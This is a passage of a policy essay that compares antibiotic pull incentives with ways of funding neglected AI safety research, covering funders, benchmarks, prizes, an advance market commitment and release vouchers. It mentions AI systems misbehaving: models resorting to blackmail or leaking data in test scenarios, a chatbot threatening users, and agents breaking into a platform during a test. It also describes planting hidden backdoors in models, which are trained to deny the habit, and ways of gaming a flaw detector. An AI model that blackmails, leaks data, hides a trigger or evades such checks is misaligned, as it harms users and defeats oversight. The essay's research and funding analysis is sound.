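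Canada and Japan had almost no sales of ceftazidime-avibactam during the ten years that Goh and colleagues studied. Cefiderocol, which regulators first approved about five years after ceftazidime-avibactam, sold little more in either country. Neither country had paid a substantial reward, but low sales alone do not show that a reward would have brought the drugs sooner. Canada's pilot, which offers a guaranteed minimum income, is meant to test whether it would.

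In the three-country example, the small country would pay $0.4 billion for a benefit of $0.5 billion, a net gain of $0.1 billion. If waiting delayed the drug and halved that benefit, the country would still gain $0.25 billion without paying. It would prefer to pay only if waiting reduced its benefit by more than 80%. This threshold is lower for a country with a better return. On the ten-year figures, the UK should pay if waiting would reduce its benefit by more than 40%.

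Goh and colleagues want governments to pay nothing for any period when the drug is unavailable to their patients. This gives companies a reason to launch promptly in countries that have promised to pay. It also makes free riding less attractive, because companies would probably launch later in countries that offer no reward. The prospect of a later launch is the weakest deterrent where resistance is still rare, since a government there may see little harm in waiting.

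### What governments have promised

Anderson and colleagues' review of incentives for antibiotics identified 28 pull incentives, of which governments had introduced 20. Most are national or regional schemes, and joint commitments have been much less specific about money:

| Commitment | What governments agreed or are considering | Who must pay |
|---|---|---|
| G7 finance ministers' statement, 2021 | More action and continued discussion of incentives | Nobody |
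| UN declaration, 2024 | A 10% cut in deaths from resistance by 2030 | Nobody |
| Draft Abuja Compact, 2026 | More money for resistance in ordinary budgets | Nobody |
| EU joint subscription, 2026 | An option to buy antibiotics together | Countries that sign a contract |
| Pneumococcal vaccine fund, 2007 | $1.5 billion for vaccine purchases | Six donors |

G7 finance ministers (2021) asked officials to "continue this dialogue and share best practice". G7 health ministers have also backed pull incentives at several meetings. These statements may help a health minister argue for money at home, but they do not require any country to spend anything. IFPMA, whose members would receive the rewards, wants the G7 and EU to put full schemes in place by 2029 and report on progress every year. A public record of which countries had paid would at least make delay more embarrassing for the others.

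The 2024 UN declaration also expressed support for push and pull incentives. Ministers are due to discuss progress in Abuja, Nigeria, from 6 to 8 December 2026. Fletcher (2026), in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*, reports that the draft Abuja Compact calls for more investment in research but notes that only about 10% of national plans on resistance have adequate funding. In a WHO survey reported in Global Issues' *‘An unfulfilled plan helps no one’* (2026), 22% of countries said they had both the necessary funding and full implementation. This figure may be higher because governments judged their own plans generously.

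The EU reform of November 2026 goes further because it can lead to contracts. Health Policy Watch reports that EU countries can jointly buy antimicrobials through multi-year subscriptions. The German Center for Infection Research explains that a contract could guarantee a manufacturer either revenue or a volume of purchases, with payment wholly or partly separate from sales. But each country decides whether to join, and the German Network against Antimicrobial Resistance is still asking the German government to find long-term funding.

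If only Germany, France and Italy joined and paid their middle shares, they would contribute $74 million a year, half of the EU's $147 million. According to comments published by the Council of the EU, an earlier EU pilot of delinked payment failed because companies were not interested, and some countries would be unable to take part in subscriptions. The Czech government asked what the new provision would add to existing law on joint procurement. The provision gives governments a clear route to a shared subscription, but they are still tempted to let others pay.

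Another part of the reform will let EU countries require companies to supply enough of a medicine for their patients, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). If a country could use this power to obtain a reserve antibiotic, it would have even less reason to join the subscription.

Governments have a harder time avoiding the cost of the EU's transferable exclusivity voucher, because every health system that uses the protected medicine pays part of it. But the highest voucher price in the earlier example, €242 million, is only about 28% of the value at approval of ten annual payments of $147 million, treating euros and dollars as equal. The rest would have to come from sales and voluntary subscriptions.

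Donors to the pneumococcal vaccine fund made enforceable pledges, backed by the World Bank, but the amounts were not proportional to GDP. Italy provided 42% of the fund, while the United States, Japan, Germany and France provided nothing. The pledges made the reward credible but did not divide the cost fairly. Donors probably agreed to them more readily because the total was fixed and the vaccine was close to completion. Antibiotics, by contrast, would need new payments for each successful drug, over decades.

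Governments could make each pledge binding only once total pledges reached an agreed amount. In the three-country example, this would protect the large and middle-sized countries from paying towards a reward that was too small to work. The small country would still prefer to stay out unless the others made their pledges depend on its joining.

### Countries outside the arrangement

A reward that rich countries fully fund may still leave poorer countries without the drug. The Center for Global Development estimated that its proposed programme would save 518,000 lives worldwide over ten years, only 4,600 of them in the UK. Benefits on that scale depend on patients in other countries getting the antibiotics. Outterson and Rex (2023), in *Global Pull Incentives for Better Antibacterials*, point out that the English pilot contracts guarantee supply in the UK but do not explicitly cover access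 elsewhere.

In *Delinking Investment in Antibiotic Research and Development from Sales Revenues* (2016), Outterson and colleagues warned that national or regional schemes would not share the benefits fairly on their own. They wanted global coordination, possibly through a body hosted by WHO. A treaty or WHO regulation could create stronger obligations on research, access and the careful use of antibiotics.

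A treaty could bind its members to pay, but countries could still refuse to join. A WHO expert group recommended that governments spend at least 0.01% of GDP on research into the health needs of poorer countries, but the target was voluntary, and by 2016 most had not met it. For the G7 and EU together, 0.01% of GDP is now $6.7 billion a year, more than the $4.17 billion that all funders spent on neglected disease research in 2023.

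Goh and colleagues would exempt low-income countries from contributing to the reward and let middle-income countries pay what they can afford. They also say access in the worst-affected regions will need additional money. Outterson and Rex suggest that paying governments coordinate their requirements on access and stewardship, building on the commitments companies already make to CARB-X. This looks more achievable than a treaty, because a few governments could put the same terms in their own contracts. It would work only if those governments also paid small companies for registration and supply abroad.

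## How far the market rewards AI safety research

New antibiotics tend to sell poorly, but companies pay for AI safety research that improves their products. The comparison with antibiotics holds only for research that companies neglect because it mainly helps competitors, the public or users of future systems.

### Who gains from safety work

Training on human feedback is the clearest example of safety research that pays. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Resistance to misuse and reliability in unusual situations have commercial value too, because customers need both before they can trust AI with important work.

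Some safety work mainly protects the developer. Tests for dangerous abilities can help a developer satisfy regulators, and "unlearning", which removes chosen knowledge from a model, can help it comply with privacy law. Other work brings in little income for anyone. A theory of how to build safe AI might take decades to become useful. Publishing a failed experiment saves other researchers from trying the same method, but doesn't benefit the company that paid for it.

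Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also judged how far each type of research would improve a company's products, help its reputation or prepare it for regulation. Their categories can be roughly grouped by who gains most:

| Who gains most | Type of research | Papers |
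|---|---|---|
| Customers, and so the developer's sales | Human feedback (31), robustness (10), honesty (3) | 44 |
| The developer, through lower legal and reputational risk | Safety tests (9), unlearning (2) | 11 |
| Unclear | Interpretability, which tries to explain a model's reasoning from its inner workings | 19 |
| The public and other developers, often later | Power-seeking (3), safety by design (2), deliberately misaligned models (1), interactions between AI systems (0), control of untrusted models (0) | 6 |

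More than half of the papers were on topics that help sell products, and only six were on topics with mostly public or distant benefits. The boundaries between these categories are unclear, however. Research on human feedback includes speculative methods that may not be profitable for years, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Interpretability could eventually help companies build better models, but Delaney and colleagues could not say how.

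Safety experiments also use computing power that a company could otherwise sell. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that research and customers share one pool of computing and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. An experiment with no commercial value therefore means either fewer sales or slower work on the next model. Gan's economic model uses assumed rather than measured shares of a company's computing: 50% for making AI more capable, 45% for customers and 5% for safety.

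### What companies publish

Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies fund. Companies may withhold research on resistance to attack so that attackers cannot learn from it, and methods that would help competitors. Both reasons apply most to commercially valuable work, so its true share is probably higher than the papers suggest. The figures also end in July 2024, before AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were widely used.

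Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to remain neglected: deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design, which looks for fundamentally safer ways to build AI. In the first area, researchers might train a model to deceive and check whether safety methods remove the fault. Such work can alarm the public and invite regulation without improving any product. Yet Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach, and they also wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues left company values out of their analysis, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce the risks of AI.

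Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research. They argue that commercial pressure and a preoccupation with distant catastrophes have led companies to study models in the laboratory and neglect the harm that products already do. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only six covered behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or users' emotional relationships with chatbots, although the company Character.AI already faced lawsuits over both.

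The comparison with universities weakens the commercial explanation. Academics devoted 6% of their papers to the same areas, only slightly more than the companies did. Safety made up a larger share of company research (16%) than of university research (12%), and papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were cited more. Universities may neglect harm from products for a different reason, since companies hold most of the data on how people use those products. But if profit alone decided what companies studied, they would probably do less work on the dangers of future systems.

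The two studies are compatible if some staff and founders care about distant risks and persuade their companies to pay for research on them. This is a source of safety research that the market does not reward, but it is fragile. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to controlling AI more intelligent than people. By September 2024 it had disbanded the team responsible. This shows that a company can drop a research programme that its customers are not paying for, though it does not show how much of the computing power the team received.

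### Does safety improve as models become more capable?

Companies compete to build more capable models. If safety improved automatically along with capability, the market would produce it as a by-product. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this by comparing models' results on safety benchmarks, or standard tests, with a general capabilities score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and calculated the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated, for each safety benchmark:

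capabilities correlation = rank correlation between models' capabilities scores and their safety scores

A correlation of 1 means two scores rank the models identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Two common tests of alignment, meaning how well a system does what people want, had correlations with capability of 0.79 and 0.62. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so these alignment tests were about as closely related to capability as another capability test would be. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks and warned of "safetywashing", in which a company presents ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety.

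Both alignment tests reward the answers that people prefer, so more capable models unsurprisingly do well. The results differ when tests measure how AI agents act. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chatbots by users. Some of the most capable models were among the least safe.

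In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that whether a benchmark measures safety or just capability can depend on how it is scored. One benchmark asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and judge whether each was unsafe. More knowledgeable models had higher overall accuracy (a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test), but were hardly better at recognising harmless records (0.16). On the benchmark's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

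In a separate set of fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information, with a correlation of –0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. This suggests that companies cannot rely on greater capability to remove such faults. The result should be treated with caution because it comes from 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and Wang and colleagues had found that an apparent trade-off between two other safety scores disappeared when they expanded their sample from seven models to 18.

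These correlations help show which improvements companies would make anyway, but not which ones would sell, because customers may pay for a property that does not improve with capability. A bank, for instance, would pay more for an agent that never leaked its clients' data.

### Money from outside the companies

Governments and foundations fund some of the research that companies might not. OpenAI's own view of the division of labour, in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, is that companies are best placed for work that needs their latest models and a lot of computing, while outsiders should also pursue theory and ideas that do not fit any company's plans. The main commitments are:

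| Source | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since October 2023 | Independent research and tests of advanced models |
| Alignment Project | Over £15 million at its launch in July 2025, £27 million by February 2026 | Alignment research, with grants of up to £1 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025, about $20 million expected in 2026 | Mostly academic research |
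| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical research, security and building up the field |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in grants nearing completion in June 2026 | Model safety, defences against biological and cyber attack, and AI's effects on young people |
| NVIDIA | Computing worth $250 million over five years, announced in October 2026 | British research on the safety and security of AI agents |

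The AI Safety Fund is a joint effort by foundations and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million. The fund will spend its remaining money on narrow, urgent projects, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, and it appears to be winding down.

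The British government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project. At the launch, Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital for commercial projects (UK government, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI later added £5.6 million. By February 2026, the project had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

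Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy, now spends far more than either fund. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

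Some of the new money goes to topics that companies had neglected. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers mainly about the safety of interactions between AI systems. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and three other funders invited proposals on that subject and offered up to $10 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Google DeepMind's participation shows that a company can see value in such research, though the sum is small and the company is sharing the cost with other funders.

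Outside funding for AI safety has grown greatly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to give money where it does the most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Manifund, itself a small funder, lists 13 funders that together gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 figure, and most of its money comes from two people, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. AI safety therefore depends on one source about as heavily as late-stage antibiotic research depends on the US government.

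These sums are still small compared with investment in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the known spending on AI resilience, or society's ability to cope with AI's effects, with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. But, like the 10/90 gap in health research, this ratio does not show how much useful work another dollar would buy. Coefficient Giving says that its impact is limited mainly by staff time, not money, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also expects to keep rejecting good proposals in favour of better ones. More money would probably help, but the field is also short of people who can do the research or judge it.

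### What a reliable total would have to define

The $1.85 billion is not comparable with the $4.17 billion that G-FINDER, the survey of neglected disease research, counted for 2023. G-FINDER traces each dollar to its original source, whereas Manifund's list counts some money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund among those that committed money to FAR.AI, a research organisation, in 2025. Schmidt Sciences also supports the AI Safety Fund, so a dollar that went from Schmidt Sciences through the fund to FAR.AI could appear in three organisations' totals.

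A survey would also have to decide when to count a grant. Redwood's $70 million covers two years, and Coefficient Giving has awarded another $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these grants commit $138 million but, if spread evenly, provide only about $58 million a year. Donated computing is harder to count, since its market price may be well above what it costs the donor. Some announced money has not yet reached anyone. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, but by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

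People would disagree most about what counts as AI safety research. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for 2025, while Manifund adds up two of its public grant lists and gets $409 million. Both figures include money for attracting and training people as well as for research. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) lists model safety as one of four areas in the OpenAI Foundation's programme, and the foundation's widely quoted $25 billion long-term commitment also includes curing diseases.

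A rule like G-FINDER's, which leaves out research the market already supports, would probably have included early work on human feedback and later dropped it. Applying the rule would require data on how much companies spend on each type of safety research, and none of the funders' totals include this data. Without it, a survey could show outside funding for a type of research growing while companies cut their own spending on it by a larger amount.

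Headcounts depend on definitions too. A rough estimate for 2025 put the field at 600 full-time workers on technical safety and 500 on other safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Such counts are more reliable for dedicated organisations than for people who do safety research as part of another job. In a tally of 954 safety papers from 2026, only 150 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder.

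### Do customers, courts and regulators make safety pay?

Some people expect the market to reward safety more as AI spreads. The British government argues that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adoption, lack of trust. If it is right, a company that solved the problem could sell AI to hospitals, banks and armies that would otherwise refuse it. Microsoft learned how damaging a visible fault can be when its Bing chatbot threatened users soon after launch.

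However, customers can reward only the safety they can recognise. A company that uses a chatbot will soon notice if it insults people or invents facts. The company is much less likely to discover that a model that behaves well in tests would act differently in a rare situation. An independent test could reveal this, but developers have a reason to prefer tests that are easy to pass.

Courts and regulators can make a company pay for harm to people who are not its customers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

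The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI violated consumer protection law. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

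How much research such cases encourage depends on how much of the damage a company expects to pay for. Suppose a $50 million project reduces by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost other people $10 billion. The project is worth $100 million to society. A company that expected to pay 30% of the damage would save only $30 million and would not fund the project. If it expected to pay more than half, it would. If publishing the method let four competitors reduce their own risks by the same amount, the benefit to society would rise to $500 million, but the first company would save no more than before.

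The California case gives developers a strong reason to improve how they contain and monitor agents during tests, because the harm has already happened and one company ran the agents. The FTC's inquiry covers safeguards in current products and the accuracy of what companies tell customers, though a company can also reduce the risk of misleading customers by promising less. Neither action does much to encourage work on theory or on methods for future systems. Legal pressure is also weaker when systems from several developers cause harm together, because a court may be unable to determine which developer was responsible.

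Legal pressure can even discourage safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company that has studied a dangerous fault in its models may be more likely to be found negligent if the fault later causes harm. Strauss and colleagues make a similar point about records of how people use AI products, which outside researchers need but which could be evidence of bias, manipulation or leaks of private data. A company worried about lawsuits may therefore fix the faults it already knows about but avoid research that would uncover new ones, or keep the results to itself.

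## Which remedies could work for AI safety

The remedies for neglected medicines could also pay for AI safety research that companies leave undone. To judge which would carry over, it helps to ask whether a sponsor can specify and check success, who would buy or use the result, whether researchers can rely on the promised payment, and whether the money will arrive in time. Grants do best on these criteria, followed by steady payments that keep evaluation teams in place. An advance market commitment (AMC) could work for a few tools that a sponsor can test objectively. A voucher for faster release of AI models would be valuable but dangerous.

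| Remedy | Can success be checked? | Who buys or uses the result? | Is the promise credible? | Does it pay in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and non-profit laboratories | By expert judgement | Developers, if they choose to | Yes, once awarded | Within weeks or months |
| Prizes | For narrow tasks | Often nobody | Yes, for small sums | Within months |
| AMC | For a few tools | Developers and government evaluators | If the money is set aside | After years of research |
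| Voucher for faster release | For a few tools | Developers with new models | Not under current US rules | After years of research |
| Subscription for evaluators | By testing the evaluators | Governments | If a law or long contract protects it | From the first year |
| List of priority problems | Only if paired with a test | Funders | No payment is promised | Only through other funding |

### How safety research differs from drug development

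A drug trial has an agreed endpoint, such as the share of patients cured after 18 months. AI safety has no equivalent, because the accidents that matter most may be rare or involve systems that nobody has built yet. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, warned that methods for evaluating AI were not mature enough for governments to rely on. It wanted tests that could either show or rule out a serious risk, and that would stay difficult as models improved. Until such tests exist, a model may pass because the test was too easy.

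A precise test can also measure the wrong thing. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard for chatbots and similar services. Developers must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Anyone with the questions can check this, but the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave as an agent working unsupervised for a day.

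Safety research also has few potential customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among American developers, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This makes adoption easier, since a researcher with a good method has to persuade three companies rather than dozens of health ministries. But it also brings back the hold-up problem, because each company can bargain the price down once the research is finished, or build its own version.

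Another difference is that safety results can speed up work on capabilities, as training on human feedback did. A tool that finds hidden flaws might help a developer work out why a training run went badly and build its next model sooner. A sponsor can ask reviewers to reject projects that seem likely to have this effect. For benchmarks, the sponsor could also use the capabilities correlation that Ren and colleagues calculated. Neither check is reliable for a method that does not exist yet.

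Time may be the most important difference. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, concluded in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. By comparison, the pneumococcal AMC took six years to go from proposal to first contracts, and the PASTEUR Act has been before Congress since 2020.

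The forecast could easily be wrong, and slower schemes would then be useful. But a funder that gives it a 50% chance of being right should also expect a 50% chance that a scheme starting in 2030 will come too late. That is a strong reason to begin with remedies that can pay out now.

### Grants and non-profit laboratories

Funders can review grant proposals quickly. The AI developer Thinking Machines asks applicants for a one-page summary and says in its *Safety Research Grants* that it will review proposals within a week of the deadline. The antibiotic funder CARB-X takes about six months. A short review is riskier when a project costs millions, but a funder can limit the risk by paying in stages.

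Staged payments need milestones, which are harder to write for safety research than for a drug. "Improve our understanding of deception" would be too vague. A better milestone would be to find the planted flaw in at least three of five models built by someone outside the project. Theory has no such test, so the funder has to rely on experts to judge whether the work is promising.

Money alone does not give outside researchers access to the models they need to study. Schmidt Sciences notes that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. The non-profit drug developer DNDi had a similar problem and solved it by getting companies to contribute compounds and manufacturing. A non-profit AI laboratory would need comparable agreements on access to unreleased models and computing power, as well as the freedom to publish results that embarrass the company providing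 them.

Developers can reduce their influence over outside research by letting someone else distribute their money. The AI Safety Fund, which several developers helped to finance, had an independent administrator, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. A non-profit laboratory with several years of funding from foundations is even more independent of developers. It can also keep a team together between projects, which small antibiotic companies often failed to do.

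The British-led Alignment Project also invites venture capital for companies that sell solutions to alignment problems, but the UK government gave no figure for this part at the launch. Venture capital can help a company that sells, say, monitoring software to banks, but it is poorly suited to safety work that the market does not reward, because investors need the company to become valuable. Like the AMR Action Fund, venture investors in AI safety would have more reason to fund neglected work if a government had promised to reward the result.

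### Prizes so far

AI safety researchers have already run several prize contests. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano describe the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, which took entries in the last two months of 2017. They planned to award $5,000 but raised the total to $15,000 because the entries were better than expected. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports on a contest about how to make a model reveal what it knows, even when people cannot check its answers.

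Later contests asked for entries that are easier to test. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* covers a 2022 contest to find tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench contest rewarded new safety benchmarks, with money from Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI held a contest to test the safety of its gpt-oss models. A participant described it in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* (ndurner).

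| Contest | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | Over 40 | $15,000 among six winners |
| ELK, first round | 30 | $70,000 among eight people |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, both rounds | Over 80 | 11 third prizes |
| SafeBench | – | $250,000 available, including three first prizes of $50,000 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss contest | Over 600 | – |

These contests were cheap and fast and attracted many entries, but they did not pay for much research. The AI Alignment Prize paid out less than $375 per entry and the ELK contest about $2,300. One participant in the AI Alignment Prize said that without it, an essay setting out a research programme would probably have been written much later or not at all. But another observer noted that all the winners seemed to work on alignment already or to have enough financial support to do so. Small prizes can therefore persuade people with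 an income to write up an idea or try a new problem, but they cannot support a team for two years.

The contests also differed in how easily judges could recognise success. Anyone can run a series of models and see whether the larger ones do worse. In the ELK contest, the organisers looked for counterexamples, cases where a proposed method would fail. A counterexample can expose a bad idea, but failing to find one does not prove that a method works, so a large prize for the same problem would be hard to award fairly.

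### An AMC for finding hidden flaws

A comment on the online forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group considering an AMC for AI safety credits, but gives no details. The following hypothetical example, in which all figures are assumed, concerns a tool that finds hidden flaws in AI models.

To test the tool, independent teams would plant flaws in a set of models. They might train one to write secure computer code except when the user mentions a particular company, and then train it to deny having this habit. The sponsor would mix 100 such models with 100 sound ones and ask the tool's maker to say which are flawed. The specification could be:

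| Property | Minimum | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Describes the flaw correctly | Also identifies what triggers it |
| Flaws found | 80 out of 100 | 95 out of 100 |
| False alarms | 5 out of 100 sound models | 1 out of 100 |
| Time per model | One week | One day |
| Price after the fund is empty | $100,000 per audit | $10,000 per audit |
| Availability | Any developer or government evaluator can buy an audit | The method is public |

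The limit on false alarms matters because serious hidden flaws are probably uncommon. If 10 of 1,000 models had one, a tool that just met the minimum would find eight of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so only 14% of its warnings would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would raise this to 45%.

To set the size of the fund, suppose the research costs $20 million, takes two years and has a 25% chance of success, and that investors want a return of 20% a year. A developer pays $100,000 for each audit, which covers the cost of carrying it out. The fund adds $1.5 million for each of the first 100 audits, or $150 million in total. If customers buy 50 audits a year, the maker receives $75 million at the end of the third year and the same at the end of the fourth. At the start of the research, this is worth:

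25% × ($75 million ÷ 1.2³ + $75 million ÷ 1.2⁴) = $19.9 million

The project just about breaks even, so the fund has to be more than seven times the cost of the research. If a second team had the same chance of success and the two would split the fund if both succeeded, the fund would have to grow to about $171 million.

The small number of developers is a serious problem. If only three companies bought audits, each for four models a year, the fund would take more than eight years to pay out. The promise would be worth about $12 million at the start, and investors would stay away. The sponsor could instead pay $115 million as soon as the tool passed the test, which would give investors the same return as the faster audits. But that would be a large prize, which the maker would receive even if nobody wanted to use the tool. Letting government evaluators buy subsidised audits would speed up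 payment while still making it depend on demand for the tool.

An AMC would also cost more than well-chosen grants. The $150 million is worth about $135 million today to a sponsor that can borrow at 3%. Grants of $20 million per attempt, each with a 25% chance of success, would cost an average of $80 million per success. The AMC would be cheaper only if fewer than 15% of the projects the sponsor chose for grants succeeded. That condition is hard to meet, though it could be met in a young field where experts disagree about which approaches are promising.

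Companies would have several ways to collect the money without making a useful tool:

| Way to game the scheme | Possible defence |
|---|---|
| Report a flaw in every model | Limit false alarms |
| Detect traces of the extra training instead of the flaw | Give the sound models a similar amount of harmless training |
| Get the answers from someone who built the test models | Have separate teams build them, with none knowing the full set |
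| Keep entering until a weak tool passes by luck | Use new models each time and limit the number of attempts |
| Audit trivial models to collect the top-up | Pay for one audit of each major release |
| Train a faulty model until the tool no longer detects the fault | Keep some of the tool's methods secret and test it again on new flaws |

A tool can pass a test by luck, especially if it gets several attempts. If passing requires finding at least 80 of 100 flaws, a tool that finds 70% of flaws in the long run has just under a 2% chance of passing a single test. With ten attempts on new sets of models, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 15%.

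Even if an instrument passed the test without any cheating, it might miss flaws that arise by accident, because flaws that people plant may be easier to find. *TAIS RFP Research Areas*, Coefficient Giving's list of research it wants to fund, gives priority to harmful behaviour that occurs when nobody is trying to cause it. The sponsor could include models in which researchers had come across such behaviour, but there may be few of them, and nobody can be sure that a supposedly sound model has no flaws. The AMC would therefore reward a useful instrument, but one that could not prove a model is safe.

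### If AI does the research

Grants could pay for more safety projects if AI did some of the research. Suppose a project costs $1 million, with $600,000 for researchers and $400,000 for computing. If AI did the researchers' work for a tenth of the price, the project would cost $460,000, and a funder could support about twice as many. The saving would be larger for theory and smaller for experiments on the biggest models, where most of the money is spent on computing.

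Pull incentives would become cheaper too. If the $20 million project above became 54% cheaper, the fund needed to attract investors would fall by the same proportion, to $69 million. AI would therefore not make grants cheaper relative to purchase promises. But when each attempt costs less, a funder can afford to try many, so choosing the right project in advance matters less. This weakens the main argument for a pull incentive, which is that developers know better than the funder which projects are likely to succeed.

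Checking results could then become the main constraint, as clinical trials do when antibiotic discovery speeds up. AI could produce more safety proposals and papers than experts have time to assess, and Coefficient Giving is already short of staff time. Funders may need to spend a larger share of their budgets on reviewers and independent replication.

An AI model used for safety research might have a hidden flaw and do poor work on methods for finding that kind of flaw, and people might not notice. A test with planted flaws helps because the sponsor knows what the flaws are and can score any tool, whether a person or an AI designed it. But cheap research also makes it easier for many teams to enter, and a weak tool could pass by luck. If a hundred teams each entered a tool that finds 70% of flaws, there would be an 81% chance that at least one passed.

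### Vouchers for faster release

A voucher scheme for AI is now conceivable because the US government has considerable control over when advanced models reach the public. A June 2026 executive order told security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists explains that participating developers are then asked to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The government also works with industry to select "trusted partners" that may use models early.

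The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. But on 12 June, ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a licensing system in practice. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reports that power over access has moved from the companies to the government.

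The government could therefore offer a voucher for a shorter review, or for earlier access for a developer's chosen customers, in return for a safety result. This voucher is hypothetical and modelled on the tropical disease voucher. A developer or laboratory would earn it by meeting a published specification, such as the one for the flaw detector, and could sell it to another company.

Such a voucher could be worth more than the $190 million price of the Egetis drug voucher. If a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion during the six months before competitors caught up, releasing it 30 days sooner would add about a sixth of that, or $333 million. A non-profit laboratory could sell such a voucher to finance further research.

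The voucher could weaken the review that is supposed to protect the public. When a company uses a drug voucher, the FDA still examines finished trials by the same standards. But evaluators of a new AI model look for dangers that nobody has described yet, and they will probably find fewer in ten days than in thirty. The company willing to pay most would often be the one with the most capable model, which may need the most careful testing. If that model helped someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims would include people who had never used it.

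Vouchers would also give the government a reason to keep ordinary reviews slow, since nobody would pay to avoid a short wait. A safer version would shorten the wait before a review but not the review itself. It would be worth little unless developers faced a long queue.

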